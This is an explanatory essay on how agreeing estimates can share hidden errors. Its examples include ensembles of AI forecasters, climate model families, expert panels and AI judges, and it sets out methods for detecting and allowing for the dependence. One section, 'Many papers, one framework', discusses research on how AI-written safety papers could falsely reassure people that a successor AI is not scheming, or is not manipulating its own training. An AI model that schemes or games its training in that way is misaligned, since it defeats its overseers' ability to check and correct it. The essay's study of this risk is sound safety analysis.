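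Other studies of forecasts found a gain from combining models. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, had five models forecast 113 real events, then searched for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among them. The best combination took two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but leaving it out reduced accuracy the most, because its forecasts differed more from the others. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly interchangeable. The search allowed no more than three forecasts from one model, so it could not have chosen all five from the best model. In a separate test without that limit, a mixture of three models still beat each of them alone. Aitchison and colleagues chose and scored the best combination on the same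 113 questions, so its advantage is probably overstated.

Douven avoided this problem by fitting weights for 15 models to 160 past questions and testing them on 94 later ones, all of which were settled after the models' training data ended. The weighted combination was more accurate than any single model or the simple averages. The models as a group were still much less accurate than the prediction market that the questions came from, even when Douven used the market's odds from the date each model's training data ended.

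Two weaker models together can sometimes match a stronger one. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, sorted 70 AI forecasters into 16 overlapping comparisons and looked in each for a pair of weaker forecasters that could match the strongest. With weights learned from earlier questions, they found one in 11 of the 16 comparisons. Each comparison had about 70 possible pairs, so finding one that succeeds is easier than picking it in advance. Adding more models to a pair did not consistently help.

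A high correlation between forecasting errors doesn't by itself show that the forecasters made the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 settled questions and found that their errors, measured as forecast minus outcome, correlated at 0.77. Two forecasters who knew the exact probability of every event would make identical forecasts, so their errors would correlate perfectly even though neither had made a mistake. The 0.77 therefore reflects both shared mistakes and the unpredictability of the events. A clearer sign of a shared mistake is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would still give estimates that were 11 points too high on average.

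Spiro also found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters had overestimated and underestimated in roughly the same subject areas as the models. This fits the idea that models pick up common mistakes from human writing, but the comparison covers only five areas.

### Many papers, one framework

AI companies increasingly use AI to do research, including research on whether the next AI will be safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that combining such research could produce far too much confidence, even if the AIs doing it are honest and every paper is correct within its stated uncertainty.

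In one hypothetical case, an AI writes ten papers, each providing evidence that its successor is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. All ten assume the same theory of AI behaviour, for instance that an AI acts according to a persona that training has selected. If nobody notices the common assumption, the papers look like ten separate reasons for confidence.

The limit on how much agreement can show when methods share a premise applies here too. Suppose the initial chance of scheming is 20%, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the AI is not scheming. Ten independent papers would reduce the chance to about 0.02%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory they share is wrong, in which case all ten results would be favourable whether or not the AI is scheming. The chance of scheming is then at least 2.4%, a hundred times higher.

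Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of dependence among papers written by AI researchers. The AI researchers may be copies of one model, or share training data and training flaws. The people who review the papers share biases, and the papers use the same methods and concepts. Human research also has the last two problems, but AI researchers can produce papers much faster than people can check how those papers depend on each other.

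Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen, but they did not measure correlations between real papers. The experiments on pooled answers make their concern about copies more plausible, though an AI has more chances to discover a mistake during a research project than when making a single estimate.

Some dependence would be easy to find, such as when two papers use the same technique. But a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated, as with the three models answering four questions. The dependence can also change suddenly. If the new AI learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time. People could ask an AI to select a few key papers so that there are fewer connections to check, but they would have to trust its judgement about which papers matter.

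## How to find shared error and allow for it

Anyone who relies on several agreeing estimates can look for shared error before the true answer is known. A good first step is to make a table with a row for each premise and a column for each estimate, like the one for the brain's computing power. Each cell gives how far and in which direction that estimate would move if the premise were false. If every estimate in a row would move a long way in the same direction, that premise is a possible source of shared error.

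The rows should cover more than data and formulas. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) point out that people's judgements also depend on each other when the people have talked or were affected by the same conditions. They prove that a larger group is more reliable than a smaller one even when such common causes can mislead everyone, as long as each person is still more likely to be competent than not. But the group's reliability then levels off below certainty as it grows.

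The table can contain only premises that somebody has noticed, so it helps to ask someone who distrusts the result to look for others. For example, Nostalgebraist, a critic of Cotra's whole model, noticed how little evidence supported its forecast of algorithmic progress.

### Change one shared input at a time

The next step is to vary each shared input across its plausible range and record how much the combined answer changes. Suppose four forecasts assume that an AI milestone needs 8, 10, 12 and 14 orders of magnitude more effective compute than developers have today. All four assume that effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year. The predicted waits range from 14 to 25 years and average 19.8.

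| Change | Average wait (years) |
|---|---|
| None | 19.8 |
| One forecast's requirement is 100 times larger | 20.7 |
| One forecast's requirement is 100 times smaller | 18.9 |
| Growth is 2.5-fold a year in all four | 27.6 |
| Growth is 10.7-fold a year in all four | 10.7 |

A hundredfold mistake about one requirement moves the average of the four forecasts by less than a year, while a plausible change in the growth rate moves it by eight or nine years. Their scatter gives a standard error of only 2.3 years.

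Changing several inputs at once can hide how much the result depends on each one, as happened when Scott Alexander made changes to Cotra's model whose effects partly cancelled. Inputs are worth changing together only after each has been tested separately, and only if an error in one would probably come with errors in the others.

The test also depends on how well the ranges are chosen. Epoch AI varied the constants in its Direct Approach, but the range for one of them was far too narrow to include the corrected value. Since people usually state ranges that are too narrow, it is safer to base a range on how much earlier estimates of the same input have changed, or on the highest and lowest figures from credible sources.

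### Compare errors where the answers are known

Questions with known answers provide more direct evidence. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, asks expert panels test questions alongside the ones he wants answered. In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence* (2002), Kallen and Cooke looked at 28 such panels. They recorded whether each expert's middle estimate for each test question was above or below the truth, then correlated these records between experts.

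In a panel of eight experts on how radioactive material disperses, the average correlation was 0.55. All eight erred in the same direction on 10 of the 23 test questions. Independent experts who overestimated and underestimated as often as these did would have all erred in the same direction on fewer than one question. Five investment managers who forecast office rents in Dutch cities had a lower average correlation, 0.32.

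Statistical tests rejected independence in only about half the panels, which Kallen and Cooke considered weaker evidence of dependence than many people would have expected. But they also noticed that the result depended on the number of test questions. The tests rejected independence in 11 of the 12 panels with at least 15 questions, and in only one of the 14 with fewer. Finding no correlation in a short record is therefore weak evidence of independence.

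A correlation also leaves out any error that is the same on every question, because it subtracts each expert's average error. The dispersion experts' estimates were too low about 65% of the time, but a correlation removes this common tendency. The average errors are therefore worth checking separately.

Ihsine and Ihsine (2026), in *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?*, compared estimates of how much work software projects would take. One set of 145 completed projects had estimates from three statistical models and a person's original estimate. The models' errors correlated with each other at 0.92 on average, so the three models were equivalent to about 1.06 independent ones. The models' errors correlated with the human errors at only 0.31 to 0.34. A reader could have predicted the high correlation among the models from a table of premises, because all three used the same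 measure of project size as their only input.

Counting joint mistakes is a simpler check for yes-or-no judgements. The three leading AI judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* were each right 91–93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

Past errors are a good guide only if the new question resembles the old ones. Election polls, for example, have a long record of shared error, but the direction of that error reversed in 2026.

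### Look for family resemblance where the answers are unknown

Climate scientists can't yet check projections for 2100, but they can measure how alike their models are. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared 24 models' simulations of 1979–1999 with observations of 35 quantities, such as rainfall and air temperature. For each model and quantity, they mapped the errors on a grid. The maps had a lot in common. For rainfall, each model's error map had a correlation of between 0.52 and 0.81 with the average map.

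They then removed the part of each map that matched the average and counted the effective number of models in two ways. One method correlates the models' errors at pairs of distant places. With M independent models, these correlations (after a standard transformation) have a variance of 1/(M − 3), so a larger variance implies fewer independent models. The other method uses the correlations between every pair of models. The eigenvalues of that table, written λ, measure how much of the variation each separate pattern of error accounts for, and

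effective number = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

The 24 models were equivalent to about 9 independent ones by the first method and 7.5 by the second. When Pennell and Reichler left the average error in, the eigenvalue method gave only 3 or 4. The lower figure is more relevant to shared error, because the average error is the part the models have in common.

Even an eigenvalue count of three or four overstates the benefit of averaging. If every pair of models had the same correlation r, the eigenvalue formula would give 24 / (1 + 23r²), while the formula for the accuracy of an average would give 24 / (1 + 23r). A count of three or four then implies that r is about 0.5, and that the average of all 24 models is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. Published effective numbers are therefore comparable only if they come from the same method.

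Much of the resemblance among climate models can be traced to their shared history. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models by the temperature and rainfall patterns they produced. They found strong similarities between models from the same institution, models that shared an atmospheric component, and successive versions of one model. According to the science magazine Eos, Kuma and colleagues used the models' code to trace the ancestry of 167 models and found 12 main families, whose members tend to give similar estimates of important climate properties. Kuma (2023) reports in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* that weighting models by family partly reconciled two generations of models that had disagreed about how much the climate warms.

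Resemblance between models is an imperfect sign of shared error. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) note in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* that good models should resemble each other wherever observations are strong enough to establish how a process works. Models can also produce the same output in different ways, or agree on today's climate but respond differently to future emissions.

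Even perfect climate models can have correlated errors. The observed climate includes chance fluctuations that no model could predict, and each model has its own, unrelated fluctuations. A perfect model's error is its own fluctuation minus the observed one. If all the fluctuations are equally large, the observed one contributes half the variance of every model's error, and any two models' errors correlate at 0.5. The correlation can therefore exaggerate how much the models' mistakes are shared, unless the period is long enough for the fluctuations to average out.

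Testing a result on newer models doesn't guarantee an independent check. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) warns that a new generation of models may keep much of the old code. Cloud simulation is a partial exception because many of its methods are new.

### Use contradictions to prove a minimum

A researcher can sometimes prove that estimators share an error without knowing any of the answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* describes how to do this with pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two AI models each accept both statements, they have accepted the same falsehood.

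Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in 10. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both also accept the true statement. These contradictions show that the shared error rate is at least 6%, but the actual rate is 10%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model gave a consistent wrong answer, which looks the same as a consistent right one.

In tests on three collections of statements, typically 8–37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false, and the contradictions proved that at least 2–11% were. The method can't show that the shared error is small, because without knowing any answers, no one can rule out that every statement both models accepted is false. It also finds the least error in the most consistent models, since training a model to avoid contradictions can leave its other mistakes in place.

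Surveys of people can contain similar contradictions. AI Impacts' median dates for AI that can do every task and AI that can do every occupation should be fairly close. They are decades apart, so at least one is probably badly wrong.

### Add an estimate that would fail for a different reason

Once a shared premise looks doubtful, an estimate that doesn't use it is often worth more than another good estimate that does. Suppose you have one estimate with a typical error of 1. You can average it with an equally accurate estimate whose error correlates with the first at r, or with a less accurate one whose typical error is k and whose error is unrelated. The variances of the plain averages are

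similar estimate: (1 + r)/2

different estimate: (1 + k²)/4

If you know k, you can lower the variance by giving the less accurate estimate less weight. The best weights reduce it to k²/(1 + k²). The table shows how large k can be before the similar estimate becomes the better choice.

| Correlation between the similar estimates | Largest k with a plain average | Largest k with the best weights |
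|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 4.4 |

If the errors of two similar estimates have a correlation of 0.9, adding the second to the first helps less than adding an unrelated estimate with four times the typical error, provided you weight the unrelated one properly.

A rough estimate can also reveal an error in other estimates if that error is larger than its own margin of error. Someone could estimate the reservoir's volume from the flow of the river and the time the reservoir took to fill. The reservoir holds 9 million cubic metres, so even an estimate that was off by 50% would show that the engineers' figure of 30 million could not be right. This applies Schupbach's criterion, because the new estimate can rule out an explanation that the old ones left open.

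In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human ratings revealed a bias that the AI judges shared. When AI judges rated how wordy the models' replies were, their ratings correlated with the replies' length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The AI judges' ratings of behaviour also tended to match the models' descriptions of themselves, while people's ratings of the same samples did not. Adding more AI judges would have made that match look better established without revealing the bias.

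When a different kind of estimate is added to a set, the estimates may still deserve unequal weights. In the software study, the human estimate was by far the most accurate of the four, with a typical error of a factor of 1.27. A plain average of all four had a typical error of a factor of 1.58, because three-quarters of the weight went to models that made nearly the same mistakes. Averaging the models together first would have given the human estimate half the weight, which was probably still too little. Ihsine and Ihsine got close to the human estimate's accuracy only with rules that gave it 85–90% of the weight. On three other sets of projects, combining the models reduced the average error by 1–9%, too little to distinguish from chance.

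More elaborate formulas can also make the combined estimate worse. Kallen and Cooke tried one that used the measured correlation to combine the eight dispersion experts' distributions. The result was very narrow and fitted the test answers far worse than a plain average.

### Include the chance that the premise is false

If you can't replace a doubtful premise, your forecast can include the possibility that it is false. Suppose four estimates of a quantity are 60, 80, 125 and 167. Their geometric mean is 100. If their common premise is true, their errors are independent and each is typically 0.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of 1.6), so the mean has a standard error of 0.1 orders of magnitude and the 90% range for the quantity is 68 to 146.

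Now suppose there is a 25% chance that the premise is false. In that case 100 is still the middle guess, but the typical error is a full order of magnitude. The forecast should be a mixture of the two cases:

probability of an outcome = 0.75 × its probability if the premise is true + 0.25 × its probability if the premise is false

The last column shows a tempting shortcut, which is to widen the original bell curve until it has the same variance as the mixture.

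| | Naive average | Mixture | One widened curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% range | 86 to 117 | 81 to 124 | 45 to 220 |
| 90% range | 68 to 146 | 14 to 690 | 15 to 680 |
| 99% range | 55 to 181 | 0.9 to 11,000 | 5 to 2,000 |
| Chance of more than 1,000 | Almost zero | 4% | 2.4% |

The naive 90% range would contain the truth only 71% of the time. The mixture barely changes the middle of the forecast but assigns far more probability to extreme outcomes. The widened curve happens to have about the right 90% range, but it assigns too little probability to both the most likely outcomes and the extreme ones.

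More estimates of the same kind hardly help. With sixteen estimates instead of four, the naive range would narrow to 83–121, but the mixture's 90% range would still be 14–690. Checking the premise can help much more. If a check cut the chance that the premise is false to 10%, the mixture's range for four estimates would narrow to 59–171. At 1%, it would be 68–147, almost the same as the naive range for four estimates.

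The extremes matter most when the forecast is for something like a cost. The expected value is about 103 under the naive forecast and about 430 under the mixture. Nearly all of the difference comes from the guess about how wrong the estimates could be if the premise fails, so anyone using an expected value should test that guess too.

The 25% is also a judgement. The best guide to it is how often similar premises have failed. Close agreement among the estimates should lower the figure only if they would probably have disagreed had the premise been false, as Perrin's values for Avogadro's number would have. The middle guess can change too. For example, if a false premise would mostly make the estimates too high, the wide part of the mixture should be centred lower.

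### When an average should be more extreme

Sometimes an average is not confident enough. Suppose an event starts with even odds, and four forecasters each have a different piece of evidence that raises its probability to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had all four pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 7/3 four times and arrive at 97%. Forecasters call the correction extremizing, which means pushing an averaged probability away from 50%. A common formula is

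new odds = (average odds)ᵃ

where a is greater than 1. The right value of a depends on how much of the evidence the forecasters share.

| Share of each forecaster's evidence that all four have | Right value of a | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 70% |
| Half | 2.5 | 89% |
| None | 4 | 97% |

Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for extremizing in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). First, individual forecasters know they lack some of the available information, so they sensibly stay closer to 50% than someone with all of it would. Second, random error can push a forecast near 0% or 100% further towards the middle than towards the end of the scale, which pulls the average towards 50%. This second effect doesn't apply to the median forecast.

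The evidence from geopolitical forecasting is good. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) developed a formula with one adjustable number and applied it to forecasts of 69 events by more than 1,300 experts. It was more accurate than several widely used ways of combining forecasts. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing random error. More complex methods, including prediction markets, also reduced bias and made better use of the information spread among forecasters. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves that if forecasters hold different information and use it accurately, a method that always stays between their lowest and highest forecasts wastes some of that information.

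Extremizing does harm when the forecasters share their evidence. Raising 70% to 89% when 70% was right adds 0.037 to the expected squared error, as much as leaving it at 70% adds when 89% was right. Extremizing also makes the forecasts of an already overconfident group worse. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) considers when a forecaster should instead move the average towards the middle. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises the concern that a is one more number to choose. Someone who picks it after seeing the outcomes can nearly always improve the past forecasts, but the same value may not improve future ones.

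*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) explains that the correction should move the average away from the probability people would have given before seeing their evidence, which is not always 50%. Suppose an event usually happens 5% of the time, and four forecasters with different evidence each raise that to 20%. Together their evidence implies a probability of 96%, but extremizing away from 50% with a = 4 would reduce 20% to 0.4%.

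A forecast may need both corrections. If four forecasters have separate evidence but share a premise that has a 25% chance of being false, their combined 97% applies only if the premise is true. If the evidence is worthless when the premise is false, the probability should be 0.75 × 97% + 0.25 × 50%, or about 85%.

### Collect estimates before people discuss them

Lorenz and colleagues found that social influence can produce agreement without accuracy, so it is better to have everyone write down an estimate, and the reasons for it, before any discussion. Discussion can still help afterwards, because people may correct mistakes or learn something new. The first answers remain as a record of how much independent support there was.

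Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, distinguish between letting a group agree on a forecast and combining its members' forecasts with a mathematical rule. An advantage of the rule is that anyone can later see what each person thought and try a different combination.

Asking for the inputs separately can reveal more than asking for the final answer. Dietrich and List describe an approach in which a panel combines its members' estimates of each input and calculates the result from the combined estimates. In their example, three experts estimate a country's employment and its output per worker, which multiply to give GDP. The median of their GDP figures is 2,900 billion euros, but their median employment multiplied by their median output per worker is 2,756 billion. The approach removes this inconsistency. In the reservoir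 example, it would also show that there were two measurements of the area and only one of the depth. It works less well when people disagree about which quantities are the inputs.

A person with no one else to ask can still get a partly different estimate. In 2009 the psychologists Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig had people estimate the dates of historical events, then asked them to assume their first answer was wrong, think about which of their assumptions might be to blame, and answer again from that new perspective. Averaging each person's two answers improved accuracy more than it did when people simply repeated the task. Averaging with another person's answer helped even more, as one would expect, since someone who thinks again still has the same knowledge and many of the same assumptions. For a forecast built on a model, the equivalent is to start again without the premise that mattered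 most in the sensitivity test.

### Could this method dismiss any consensus?

Any two estimates share something, even if only arithmetic, so a determined critic could call any consensus an illusion. Hockey Schtick's *Paper* (2010), a climate blog post, used the study of 24 climate models in roughly this way. It reported that the models shared code and limitations, then argued that observed warming had been far below the models' predictions.

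Pennell and Reichler concluded that combining the models could lead to overconfident predictions. That is a reason to widen the range of predicted warming in both directions. A critic who argues that the models predict too much warming needs evidence about the direction of their shared error, which the effective number of models can't provide.

How much a shared premise matters also depends on how likely it is to be false. In the example of the four estimates, a premise with a 1% chance of being false left the 90% range almost unchanged. Abramowitz and colleagues similarly argue that sharing the equations of fluid motion is no reason to count climate models as dependent, because physicists have tested those equations thoroughly.

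A critic discounting a consensus should be able to name the shared premise, say how likely it is to be false, and show how far the answer would move if it were. They should also explain why the estimates would still have agreed with a false premise. Someone who rejected Perrin's evidence because all his methods assumed molecules could not have explained why those methods agreed if molecules did not exist. An objection to the growth rate in Cotra's model can meet all these conditions.

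The hardest premises to allow for are those nobody has thought of. We can reasonably allow for them by looking at how often similar estimates have failed, which Bailey's comparisons of measurements make possible in physics and medicine. But the same allowance applies to the critic's own estimate, which may also depend on something nobody has noticed.
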